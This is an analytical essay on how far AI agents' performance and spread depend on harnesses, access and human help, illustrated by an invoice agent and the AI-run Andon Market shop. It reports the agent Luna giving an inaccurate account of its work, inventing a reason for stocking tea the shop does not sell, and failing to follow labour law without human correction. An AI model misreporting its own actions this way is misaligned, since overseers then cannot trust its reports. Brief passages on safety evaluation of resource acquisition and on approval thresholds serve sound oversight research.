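# Measuring how far the spread of AI agents depends on tooling that people built for them

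## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Nearly all the agents that firms now use to write software, answer customers or keep accounts are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text. They also work inside software, accounts and procedures that people prepared for them. One explanation of their success is that agents spread only because people built this tooling first. If so, agents will reach a new trade about as fast as people can prepare it for them; otherwise, a better model might be enough.

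### An agent that processes invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month, mostly as PDFs attached to emails. A clerk used to open each one, find its purchase order, compare the quantities with what the warehouse had received, enter the invoice in the accounting system and schedule the payment. The firm gives this work to an AI agent. Four months later, the agent gets 940 invoices in 1,000 right, and the finance director tells a trade magazine that AI can now do accounts payable.

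The firm rents the *model* from an AI developer. A model is the trained system that reads text or images and produces the next output, and this one is the same model that other customers use to draft letters or fix code. Two programmers at the wholesaler spent six weeks on the rest of the software: a converter that turns the PDF into clean text, a tool for searching purchase orders, two pages of instructions about the firm's tax codes, a check that stops an invoice from going into the books twice. All of that is the *harness*, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. (Many papers use "scaffold" or "scaffolding" for the same thing.)

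Next, the finance department created a login for the agent in the accounting system, and the bank allowed that login to prepare payments but not release them. Permissions like these, along with payment cards, leases and legal identity, make up the agent's *access*, which is what it needs from institutions and cannot get from code. The clerk still approves every payment above €5,000 and phones the supplier when a scan is illegible. Her work is *live human help*, which covers anything people do during a run, including physical work. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, employees of the start-up Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

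So the finance director's 94% is the combined result of a model, a harness, a set of permissions and a clerk, and the number alone isn't enough to determine which of them the firm could have done without.

The vocabulary that separates model from harness is recent. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, used the equation agent = model + harness and defined the harness as everything that is not the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, dates the spread of the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the equation rests on two undefined terms, and compares it to Newton's F = ma, which is useful despite the same flaw. It also gives a workable test for telling the two apart, which is that improving the model changes its trained parameters and improving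 the harness does not.

Defining the harness as everything except the model is too broad for measurement, because it includes the bank's permission and the clerk's phone calls. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) even lists the selection of the underlying model and its settings among the parts of a harness, so somebody comparing two harnesses in that sense may have changed the model as well. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that the field lacks a definition for deciding whether a concrete system is a harness. A narrower definition, which avoids most of these problems, limits the harness to prompts, tools, memory, the control loop and automatic checks. The choice of model, the access and the live human help then fall outside the harness, and an experimenter has to record each of them separately.

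### One invoice through the loop

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context $c$ to an output $y$, written $y = LM_m(c)$. The context is all the text and images that the model receives in one call. Nothing carries over between calls unless the harness puts it into the next context, so a multi-step task needs software that repeatedly calls the model and rebuilds its context.

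Say an invoice arrives from a packaging supplier for 400 cartons at €2.10, or €840. The harness converts the PDF to text and builds a context from that text, the instructions about tax codes and a list of available tools. The model reads this context and produces a structured request to search the purchase orders for the number printed on the invoice. Nothing has happened in the accounting system yet. The harness checks that the request is well formed, runs the search, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The order also shows 400 cartons at €2.10. The model then requests the warehouse record, and the harness fetches it. The record shows that only 380 cartons arrived.

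On the next call the model proposes to book €798 and ask the supplier for a credit note of €42. The programmers wrote a rule that any correction above 2% of the invoice total needs a person's approval, and this one is 5%, so the harness holds the entry and puts it in the clerk's queue. Once she approves it, the harness makes the entry, the model produces a closing message with no further requests, and the run ends.

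At step $t$, the harness builds a context $c_t$, the model returns $y_t = LM_m(c_t)$, and the harness executes whatever $y_t$ requests and obtains a result $r_t$. In the simplest case, $c_{t+1}$ is $c_t$ with $y_t$ and $r_t$ appended. More elaborate harnesses summarise or drop older material when the context fills up.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, stress that a proposed action is not yet an executed one, and they divide the harness into six components by what each does in the loop. The wholesaler's harness has all six:

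- an observation interface (the PDF converter)
- a context manager, which selects the instructions and records that go into each call
- a control loop that handles retries and stopping
- an action interface, which turns a request into a database entry
- a store for state and products, such as the log of invoices already handled
- a layer for verification and governance, where the 2% rule sits

The model determined that the short delivery called for a credit note. Without the warehouse tool, which the programmers supplied, it would have had no information that the delivery was short. It is hard to say how much of the correct booking is due to the model and how much to the tool, and for a single invoice the question may have no answer. But one can change one part, leave the others alone and count how many invoices are still booked correctly.

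A useful test compares two kinds of harness. A *minimal harness* is small, general-purpose and the same for every model and task: a basic loop and a few general tools, such as a command line and the ability to read and write files. A *tailored harness* is one that people built or tuned for a particular task, business or model, as the two programmers did. Removing the harness entirely would be a poor test, because a model with no software around it returns one piece of text and stops, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats as the degenerate case of an agent. Such a model cannot book invoices, whatever its abilities, so the claim that agents need *some* harness is true by construction and not worth testing. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared harnesses on public leaderboard data, warn that such results depend on the baseline, and that many harnesses would look far more impressive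 next to one without any tools.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that the wholesaler's agent works only because of those six weeks of programming implies that it wouldn't work without them. Nobody observed what would have happened if the programmers had spent the six weeks on something else. The 940 correct invoices can't settle the claim, because the agent had the tooling for all of them, and a hundred more wholesalers with the same set-up would add nothing on this point. Testing the claim requires a comparison with a case where the tooling is absent, and people who make the claim may have any of three different absences in mind.

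The *performance version* of the claim is that the agent fails without a tailored harness. A test would run the same model on the same 1,000 invoices, with the same login and budget, once in the tailored harness and once in a minimal one. The difference in outcome is the *harness gap*. If the tailored harness yields 940 correct invoices and the minimal one yields 910, the gap is three percentage points and the programmers' work was a refinement. If the minimal one yields 200, at least 740 of the 940 successes depended on that work. Over many invoices, necessity is a matter of degree, and a yes or no would rarely be accurate.

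The *construction version* of the claim is that the agent could not have built that harness. In this test, the agent starts without the tooling and may build its own. It gets the minimal harness, the accounting system's manual, a test copy of the books and some time. It might write a search tool for purchase orders, or work out the tax codes from last year's entries and keep them in a file. Anything like this that the agent writes or sets up during the experiment is *self-built tooling*, and the test measures how far it raises the result towards 940. Access has to stay fixed, because an agent that cannot sign a bank mandate would otherwise fail for a reason unrelated to its skill at building software.

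The *adoption version* of the claim is that the spread of agents among firms depends on the tooling rather than the model. Testing it requires data on many firms or industries, not a run on a set of invoices. The data must include some cases where the tooling arrived while the models stayed much the same, and others where a better model arrived while the tooling did not change.

All three versions could be true together, but none implies another. An agent that manages only 200 invoices in a minimal harness might build the missing tools itself in an afternoon, in which case the performance version holds and the construction version fails. If the agent did well in a minimal harness but firms still refused to buy it until a vendor offered an audit log and a connector to their accounting software, only the adoption version would be true. The adoption version can also fail while the other two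 hold. A firm may have had a tailored harness since an earlier model but left it idle because that model made too many errors, then switched the agent on when a better model brought the error rate below the clerk's. The agent needed the harness and might never have been able to write it, but the date of adoption depended on the model.

### What people in the field hold

Engineers who build agents tend to give the harness at least as much weight as the model. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, holds that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one, and that the harness accounts for most of the gap between what models can do and what users see them do. His evidence comes partly from his own practice and partly from Trivedy's team, which moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by changing only the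 harness. The comparison rightly holds the model fixed, but engineers had built both harnesses. It therefore shows that one tailored harness can be much better than another, but not how the model would have done in a minimal one.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* goes further and states that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. This describes the loop accurately enough, since the model receives only what the harness passes to it, but it doesn't follow that the harness alone determines performance. The warehouse tool made it possible to notice the 20 missing cartons, but a weaker model with the same tool might still have booked €840.

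Osmani also makes a point that bears on the construction version. He writes that a good harness grows gradually and that each rule in it should trace back to a particular mistake somebody saw the agent make, so nobody can download the right harness for their own codebase. If he is right, noticing in week three that the agent booked freight under the wrong tax code was harder than writing the software for the wholesaler's harness. To replace the programmers, an agent has to detect its own errors, which is a different skill from writing a search tool.

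Anthropic, which develops Claude, takes a position somewhere in between. Its guide, *Agent Harness Design*, treats a harness as a set of assumptions about what Claude cannot do alone and advises developers to retest them as the model improves. Osmani gives an example of an assumption that stopped being true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so he wrote code to counteract this. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly lacked the habit, and the code became useless. He does not conclude that harnesses will disappear, because better models make harder tasks possible and those tasks need new support. An engineer at Anthropic reports a similar sequence from work on front-end design and long-running coding. Better prompts and harnesses raised Claude's performance well above its baseline, but the gains then levelled off, and the engineer tried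 a more elaborate design with several agents to get past that limit.

Andon Labs, the company that supplied the staff for Anthropic's shop, expects a more drastic change. In its entry in the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, the company writes that the industry is rushing to build software around today's AI, but that by 2027 models will be useful without it, and the only software still necessary will be safety protocols to align and control them. Andon Labs has a stake in this forecast because it builds organisations meant to run without people in the loop. The forecast can be checked soon, but its weak point is the word "useful", since an agent that books 200 invoices in 1,000 correctly is useful to somebody. The exception for safety protocols is also broader than it looks. The 2% rule and the duplicate check at the wholesaler are controls on the agent, so a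 good part of what the two programmers wrote could still be needed as safety protocols.

Gundlach and colleagues expect the opposite, that harnesses will stay important or become more so. They present this as a personal view and acknowledge that more powerful models may no longer need advanced harnesses, perhaps because they will design tools as they need them, but they find that less likely. Both forecasts could be partly right. If agents come to write their own tools on the spot, those tools may matter more than ever, even though nobody will have had to build them in advance. Gundlach and colleagues would then be right about harnesses, and Andon Labs would be right that the rush to build them was a passing phase. The forecasts differ mostly on the construction version of the claim, for which there is less evidence than opinion.

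On adoption, the venture capital firm a16z argues that in specialised industries the value comes less from the model's raw capability than from the scaffolding that makes its output trustworthy, compliant and usable. It cites the large joint ventures that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced to configure their models for business customers. As an investor in software companies, the firm has reasons to like this conclusion. The joint ventures are still decent evidence that the developers themselves do not expect their models to be ready for business use without further work. But they fit equally well with the older idea in economics that any new technology needs complementary investment before it yields returns, in which case the pattern would not be specific to AI.

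### An earlier attempt at a common unit

The question is older than the word "harness". In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) asked how much a finished model gains from additions, and expressed the gain in terms of training compute, the computation used to train a model. To calculate this "compute-equivalent gain", they measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, then its performance $p^*$ with the addition. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the addition. The gain is $C'/C$.

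Toolformer, for example, was a model of 6.7 billion parameters, trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so they put the gain above 20. Most of the additions they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Their only usable case for agents was a system called LATS, which had a gain above 10 on a set of programming problems.

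Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took their figures from other papers and said they were not very confident in any single estimate. Only some of the additions they surveyed were harness in the strict sense. Toolformer, for example, involved changing the model's parameters, so by the test given above its gain is partly a gain in the model. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem as the plain model it was compared with, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the design of the harness and how much from the extra computation. Davidson and colleagues also left human labour out of their costs. This was a side issue for them, but labour is the main quantity needed to measure how much people supplied.

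### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of adoption depend heavily on which version of the claim is true. If 40,000 firms like the wholesaler each needed two programmers for six weeks, the work would take 480,000 programmer-weeks, or about 10,000 programmer-years, and 2,000 specialists would need five years to finish it. If one harness could serve a hundred firms with a week of adjustment at each, the same specialists would finish in under six months. If the next model needed only a minimal harness, the firms would wait only for its release and a login. These figures are invented, but the large differences between them are the reason to measure the harness gap before extrapolating from a few successful deployments.

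The other use is in AI safety, where evaluators want to know whether an AI system could acquire resources unaided, for example by earning money, renting computers or opening accounts. An agent's profit in a business that people set up for it is little evidence of this ability. Failure in a minimal harness is not very reassuring either, because harnesses are easy to get. Guo and colleagues name several open-source ones, including OpenHands and OpenClaw, which an agent could download or a person could give it. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer because many people can add to a finished model cheaply. Under this buffer, protective measures would start at a level of capability below the one that looks dangerous.

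Access and commercial judgement then become the things to watch, and tooling can't guarantee commercial judgement. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models think up businesses and run them for real money, all fifteen listed businesses had each lost between $18 and $503. We can't tell from a loss alone whether the model, the harness or the access was at fault.

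## Recording and costing what people supplied

To work out how much of a result came from the model, the harness and the people around them, someone has to record what the people did. This is tedious, and very hard to do months later, because people forget which sentences they added to a prompt in response to earlier problems.

### What to write down

The record has eight headings:

- prompts, meaning all the text that people wrote for the model, including its goal
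- tools, the software that lets the agent look something up or carry something out
- workflow rules, such as the order of steps and the conditions for stopping
- checks, which block, flag or undo an action
- access
- capital, meaning money, stock and equipment that the agent did not earn
- physical labour
- other live human help

Physical labour has a separate heading from other live human help because a better model or harness might make an approval or a correction unnecessary, but would not remove the need for someone to carry boxes.

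Each entry then needs a date and the hours the item took. It also needs to record whether people made the item before or during the run, whether it is general or specific to the task, and whether it gives the agent a means of doing something or makes a decision for it. The entry for the wholesaler's duplicate check might record a date of 3 March, eleven hours of work, and that the check was made before the run. It would class the check as general, because any firm that pays invoices could use it, and as making a decision, because it blocks a second booking whatever the model proposes.

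Timing matters mostly for cost, because many tasks can share work done before a run, while work done during a run tends to recur. Repairs to the harness are harder to handle. If the programmers add a rule in week three because the agent keeps booking freight under the wrong tax code, that rule is work done during the run, but it also means that earlier and later invoices went through different harnesses. Scope matters for the later comparison, because an experimenter who strips a tailored harness down to a minimal one can keep general tools such as the command line but must remove task-specific ones such as the purchase-order search.

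The distinction between means and decisions is the hardest to apply and probably the most informative. The purchase-order search is a means, because the agent still has to decide when to search and how to interpret the result. The rule that sends corrections above 2% to the clerk is a decision that people made in advance. One way to classify an entry is to imagine deleting it. The entry is a means if the agent could no longer do something without it, and a decision if the agent would have to choose for itself. Many entries are both and are best split. For example, the two pages on tax codes contain facts that no model could have guessed, and probably also a line or two like "when in doubt, use the standard rate".

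For live help, the record should also show who noticed the problem. An agent that stops to ask about an illegible scan has detected its own limit. If the clerk finds a wrong booking at the end of the month, she has detected the error as well as correcting it. Tooling that agents build for themselves goes on a separate list.

### The record for Andon Market

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, on April 1, 2026, and put an agent called Luna in charge of it. The shop's starting terms come from Observer and from News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) gives some detail on the software. Information on permits and personnel comes from bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's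 reporting. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays the New York Times, describes the staff's daily work. The list of tools comes from *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Luna's own blog describing its position 13 days in. The classification in the table is a judgement, and several cells are open to argument.

| What people supplied | When | Scope | Means or decision | Source |
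|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: open a shop and make a profit | Before | Task-specific | Decision | News Anyway |
| Tools: banking, procurement, sales data, email, Slack, telephone | Before, with repairs during the run | Mostly general | Means | Luna |
| Workflow rules: a lead agent passes procurement, customer messages and logistics to sub-agents | Before | General | Decision | Lichtenberg |
| Checks: software compares the agent's behaviour with its prompt and alerts the lab | Before | General | Decision, once staff act on an alert | News Anyway |
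| Access: a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a corporate card | Before | Lease task-specific, card general | Means | Observer |
| Access: permits, a legal employer for the staff | Before and during | Task-specific | Means | bzh.life |
| Capital: $100,000 | Before | General | Means | Observer |
| Physical labour: unlocking the shop, stocking shelves, watching for shoplifters | During | Task-specific | Means | Entrepreneur |
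| Live help: researchers evaluate the agent's messages to staff | During | Task-specific | Decision, where they step in | Entrepreneur |

The lease is arguably a decision as well as a means. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs signed the lease and then handed the space to the agent, so people chose the site, which is one of the larger decisions for a shop. The employment contracts are also a mixed entry. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works there and guarantees their pay, which gives the agent a workforce it could not legally hire. But the lab's team also handles personnel matters, and people sort out the pay when the agent cancels a shift.

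Security cameras are a different kind of borderline case. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) lists them with email, a phone line and the card as channels through which the agent runs the shop. But the agent arranged for the alarm company ADT to install a security system. If the cameras came with that system, they belong on the list of things the agent set up using capital that people supplied.

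### What the agent decided and what people corrected

The agent made many decisions, and most of them are undisputed. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It posted jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with the camera off. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also registered the business for rubbish collection.

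By its own description, it also had clear limits. It had no body, so it could not stock shelves or move furniture. It could not create an account on a site like Hacker News, even with permission. Some of its tools had bugs, and others lacked useful features. When a checkout tool broke, it had no way around the fault and reported it to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at the lab.

Accounts differ on how often people approved the agent's decisions. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that such businesses run without a single human decision-maker. The agent's blog claims that no human gave prior approval for examples it lists from one week, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changes to the staff schedule. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who concluded after a visit that people still have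 to rubber-stamp any decision. A clerk called Felix told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

A log of which decisions people made and which the AI made would answer most of these questions. Somebody on Hacker News asked for one in April. The reply was the agent's blog post, which describes the work but contains no log. The post is also weak evidence because the agent's descriptions of its own work aren't reliable. In an NBC News interview recounted by Moneywise, the agent explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea for the shop, although the shop doesn't sell tea. It emailed a correction within minutes.

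The best-documented decision is a dismissal in August. The agent had written an attendance policy after the shop opened and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Eventually people at Andon Labs asked the agent to search its memory for policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. The agent recommended dismissal, and the lab's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs acknowledged its part, and Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* quotes the lab's remark that the agent "needed a nudge from us".

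The event reported as "AI fires employee" takes up at least five entries in the record. The policy was self-built tooling. People noticed that the agent wasn't applying the policy and told the agent where to look. The agent made the assessment, and people then approved it and carried it out. The agent contributed the judgement that the lateness justified dismissal, but only after somebody asked it the leading question "is this employee still a good fit?"

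Even with this much reporting, it isn't clear which component failed. According to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), the lab said the handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory". If the lab had to supply the text again, the harness had lost it, but if a search brought it back, the memory worked and the agent hadn't searched it. These faults have different remedies, and one line in a log would have been enough to distinguish them. Accounts of what came before the dismissal also differ. Stan describes months of progressive warnings and extra training, while Entrepreneur counts 27 late arrivals among the staff that drew nothing stronger than "no worries".

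Other corrections were smaller. The agent at first scheduled too few people for the weekend peak, and changed the rota after talking to the team. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report that draws on Spiegel Online, says the lab stepped in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law unless employees watched for this themselves. The clerks also correct the agent in ways that leave no record. The agent repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked for its removal. When it sends a clerk to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop in the morning, told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

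None of these reports gives the hours people worked. Andon Labs' earlier *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by the team, which could mean anything from ten minutes a week to a full-time job.

### The shop's losses

Reports of the shop's losses conflict. According to bzh.life, the shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. Entrepreneur reports a loss of $62,000 after about four months. In September, etailment reported that just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 budget remained, and SFGate's reporter also gives $60,000. A loss of $62,000 would have left $38,000, and an unprofitable shop would not have earned back the $22,000 difference in a month. Perhaps someone misreported a $62,000 balance as a loss, or perhaps the larger figure includes costs that were not paid from the agent's account.

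Some costs must fall outside that account, whichever figure is right. If the budget has fallen by about $40,000 and revenue was about $20,000, as etailment reports, the shop spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent for those months was $37,500, and Andon Labs paid Anthropic about $20,000 for the model. That would leave $2,500 for five months of wages, stock and decoration, which is too little for a shop with two or three employees. So Andon Labs probably pays for the wages, the model, or both separately, and the balance on the agent's account is not the profit or loss of the business. The record should therefore include the capital and note which costs it has to cover.

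The agent's own forecasts were optimistic. In the spring it estimated monthly costs at $14,300 and monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. Revenue over five months was $20,000, an average of $4,000 a month. Either sales fell once the novelty wore off or the estimate was too high from the start.

### Hours per task

With hours in the record, the cost of human help is easy to calculate. Let $F$ be the hours people spend building the harness, $N$ the number of tasks it serves, and $v$ the average hours of live help per task. People then spend

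$$\frac{F}{N} + v$$

hours on each task. Suppose that $F$ is 400 hours, $v$ is 0.1 hours (six minutes), and a person working unaided needs 1.5 hours. If the harness serves 1,000 tasks, each one costs 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 human hours. At 100,000 tasks the cost is 0.004 + 0.1 = 0.104 hours. At only 100 tasks it is 4.1 hours, and the firm would have done better without the agent. Writing $h$ for the unaided time, the break-even point is

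$$N^* = \frac{F}{h - v} = \frac{400}{1.4} \approx 286 \text{ tasks.}$$

If $v$ is as large as $h$, no number of tasks is enough.

Now suppose that the agent gets every task right with this harness and none in a minimal one. The harness gap is then as large as it can be, and all 100,000 successes depend on what people built. Yet people spend 10,400 hours in total, compared with the 150,000 they would have spent doing the work themselves. An agent can therefore depend entirely on human-built tooling and still save people most of the time the work would take. At that volume, building the harness accounts for little of the total, so halving $F$ saves only 200 hours, while halving $v$ saves 5,000.

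A harness can also take a lot of work to build even when the agent barely depends on it. Suppose a harness raises correct results from 910 to 940 in 1,000, and a person has to spend 1.5 hours redoing each failure. The harness saves 45 hours per 1,000 tasks, so if it took 400 hours to build, it starts saving time overall only after about 8,900 tasks. A small firm would probably spend more hours building it than it would save. A claim about how fast agents can spread therefore needs to account for both how much a harness improves results and how much work it takes to build.

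The formula should also include the time people spend redoing tasks. If a share $s$ of results is correct and a person redoes the rest, the human time per task becomes $F/N + v + (1-s)h$. With $s$ at 0.94 and 1,000 tasks, it rises from 0.5 to 0.59 hours. This optimistically assumes that finding the errors takes no time. If the clerk has to check every booking to find the 60 wrong ones, the checking time goes into $v$ and may be its largest component.

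Which hours of human labour count also depends on the comparison. At Andon Market the clerks stock shelves and greet customers, but they would do this under a human manager too, so those hours cancel out. The time Rivera spends directing the agent does not cancel out, and neither do the hours of the lab's liaison or of the researchers who read the messages, except for any reading that serves the research rather than the shop. Including all human labour in $v$ would make the agent look far more dependent than it is, while leaving out the clerks' corrections would make it look less dependent than it is. In its instructions for Project Vend, the earlier shop experiment, Anthropic set an hourly fee for physical work by Andon Labs' staff, so that at least this part of the help appeared in the agent's accounts.

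The total cost includes running the models as well as human hours. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks and paid well under a dollar per task for the models, which is negligible compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. At Andon Market, the model cost about as much as the shop took in, because an agent that watches over a shop all day incurs charges even when nobody buys anything.

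### Upkeep, and how many tasks share the cost

The formula treats $F$ as something people pay once, and harnesses rarely work like that. Suppliers change their invoice formats, a checkout tool breaks, a new model makes an old workaround useless. If upkeep takes $U$ hours a month and the agent handles $n$ tasks a month, the cost per task is

$$\frac{F}{N} + \frac{U}{n} + v.$$

The middle term shrinks only when monthly volume rises, however long the harness runs. If $U$ is 40 hours a month, a firm with 1,000 tasks a month spends 0.04 hours per task on upkeep, which it won't notice, while a firm with 50 tasks spends 0.8 hours. Upkeep cuts the smaller firm's saving per task from 1.4 hours to 0.6, which moves its break-even point from 286 tasks to 667, or from under six months to more than thirteen.

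A harness may not last that long. If the small firm has to rebuild from scratch every five months, each version serves only 250 tasks, fewer than even the original 286. Frequent new models can therefore make agents more expensive for low-volume users, at least until a model arrives that needs much less harness. Changing models also makes experiments harder to interpret. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened and on Claude Fable 5 in July, so the results for the five months can't be attributed to any single model.

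$N$ is also uncertain, in its case because harnesses can be shared. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that opens the software behind its own businesses to others, so far as a research preview with a waiting list. It supplies an agent with email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure computing environment. If it works for other firms, the hours that went into Luna's tools will be spread over many more businesses, and the share that falls on one San Francisco shop will become very small. The site, the permits and the staff cannot be shared this way. The hours per shop are therefore likely to fall first for the general part of the harness, and access and live help will make up most of what remains.

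Evidence on $v$ is thin, and some of it is easy to misread. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This is strong evidence against the idea that such agents work alone, but it doesn't give a value for $v$, which also depends on how long each intervention took. Suppose a person would need six hours for such a task and half the tasks need help. At six minutes per intervention, $v$ is 0.05 hours. At three hours, $v$ is 1.5, and the agent still saves 4.5 hours per task before counting the work of building the harness. A simple count also gives a click on "approve" the same weight as a complete change of plan. The figure covers only successful tasks, so any time people spent on failed attempts has to be added.

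### Publishing the harness with the score

Most published results for agents come without such a record. A typical leaderboard entry gives only a model's name and a score. Zhang and colleagues argue that these scores should not be used to compare models on long tasks unless the harness is public. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's score differs by 9.5 percentage points between two harnesses. A firm thinking of buying an agent has a more practical reason to want such a record, because a score of 80% doesn't show whether the harness took two days or a year to write.

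Their proposal is a "Harness Card" to accompany every score. It has seven layers:

- execution: the computing environment, file and network access, time limits and maximum number of steps
- tools: the list of tools, how the harness describes them to the model, and how it reports errors
- context: how much text the model receives, and how the harness retrieves, shortens and stores it
- scheduling: the control loop, with its rules for stopping, retrying, delegating and escalating
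- observability: the logs, and whether somebody can audit a failure afterwards
- verification: tests, self-checks and the detection of anomalies
- governance: permissions, limits on side effects, the handling of secrets, and the points where a human has to approve

The card covers tools, workflow rules and checks well, but access only in part. It was designed for benchmarks that run inside a sealed computer, and it has gaps when used for a business. It has no field for capital or physical labour, or for unplanned corrections like the nudge at Andon Market, though it does have a place for approval points. The minimum fields don't include the text of the prompts, which is odd because people often put most of their knowledge of the task there. They also omit hours, so a card shows what people supplied but not how long it took them. Most of this would be fixed if each line also gave a date, a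 number of hours and whether the item was a means or a decision.

Measuring dependence on people requires separating the model from its harness. The objection that this separation is artificial, because customers buy the two as a unit, therefore has little force here. Zhang and colleagues accept the objection for deployment but reject it for comparisons between models.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Companies that sell agents compete partly on their harnesses, so they will not want to publish their designs. Zhang and colleagues expect this competition to continue, which is one reason they doubt that everyone will adopt a single standard harness. However, a card reveals much less than source code does. The example card for the most elaborate harness in their experiment has seven short lines, including one for how the harness shortens old steps and caps the context at 32,000 tokens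 (word fragments). Nobody could rebuild the harness from those seven lines; the full specification in their appendix takes 25 rows. A company could reasonably publish the short version and show the long one to an auditor.

Some details should probably stay confidential even where competitors aren't a concern. A supplier who knows that the wholesaler's agent sends only corrections above 2% to the clerk knows how much it can overcharge without the clerk checking. The report can give readers most of what matters by saying that a threshold exists and how often it stopped a payment.

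A company that changes its harness every week would have to issue a new card every week, and a score from March may describe software that no longer exists. Version numbers and dates identify which software a score describes. To keep the scores current, developers could rerun a small fixed set of tasks after each major change. This is affordable for software tasks. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with nine combinations of model and harness, cost $215.79 in model fees. Five months of running a shop on Union Street can't be repeated, so the only option there is to log each change on the day it happens.

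Zhang and colleagues leave open a problem they call adversarial harness selection. A developer can try forty harnesses on a benchmark, publish the best score and disclose that harness in full. Even though every field on the card would be accurate, a reader would still underestimate the human effort behind the result. Reporting how many harnesses the developer tried and how many hours went into tuning them would fix this, but developers with a good score have little reason to volunteer either number.

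## Choosing the conditions to compare

After listing what people supplied to the agent, an experimenter can measure how much its spread depends on those things by running it again without some of them. The difference in spread between the two runs will depend on which ones the experimenter removes.

### Even "no harness" is a harness

A bare model cannot act, so every usable baseline contains some software, even if it is described as having no harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official leaderboard uses no harness. But the paper also prints the prompt that every model receives, which instructs the model to win the game and states that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn, giving it a small memory. ARC Prize's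 documentation describes a component that turns the model's reply into exactly one valid move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

All of these choices are defensible, but different ones would have given a different baseline. If the wholesaler's minimal harness could read and write files but not open a network connection, the agent would book no invoices, and the gap to the tailored harness would be 94 percentage points. If the minimal harness also had a command line that could reach the accounting system, the same model might book 200 invoices in 1,000, and the gap would be 74 points, with no change to the model or the tailored harness. A report that publishes a gap therefore needs to describe its baseline.

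### Five conditions

| Condition | What the worker gets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness | A basic loop and a few general tools | How far does the model get with software that nobody made for this job? |
| Tailored harness | Everything people built for the job | How well does the finished system work? |
| Self-built tooling | The minimal harness, plus manuals and time to build | Could the agent have done the programmers' work? |
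| Harness without the model | The tailored harness, with a weak model or a fixed script in the model's place | How much does the software do alone? |
| Person with the same tools | The same login, information and tools, for an employee new to the job | Would anybody need this tooling? |

To test the performance version of the claim, an experimenter compares the tailored harness with the minimal one. Testing the construction version also requires the self-built condition, and the remaining performance gap between the self-built and tailored harnesses shows what people still contributed. An agent that spends ten hours building tools for invoices also spends that time thinking about invoices, so the minimal condition should get the same total computation. Otherwise the experimenter may credit the tools with gains that came from the extra computation.

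The adoption version needs data on firms, but the minimal harness is useful there too. Rerunning it with each new model shows roughly when a firm in a given trade could have managed without tailored software. Researchers can then check whether firms in that trade started using agents around that time or only after a vendor delivered the tooling.

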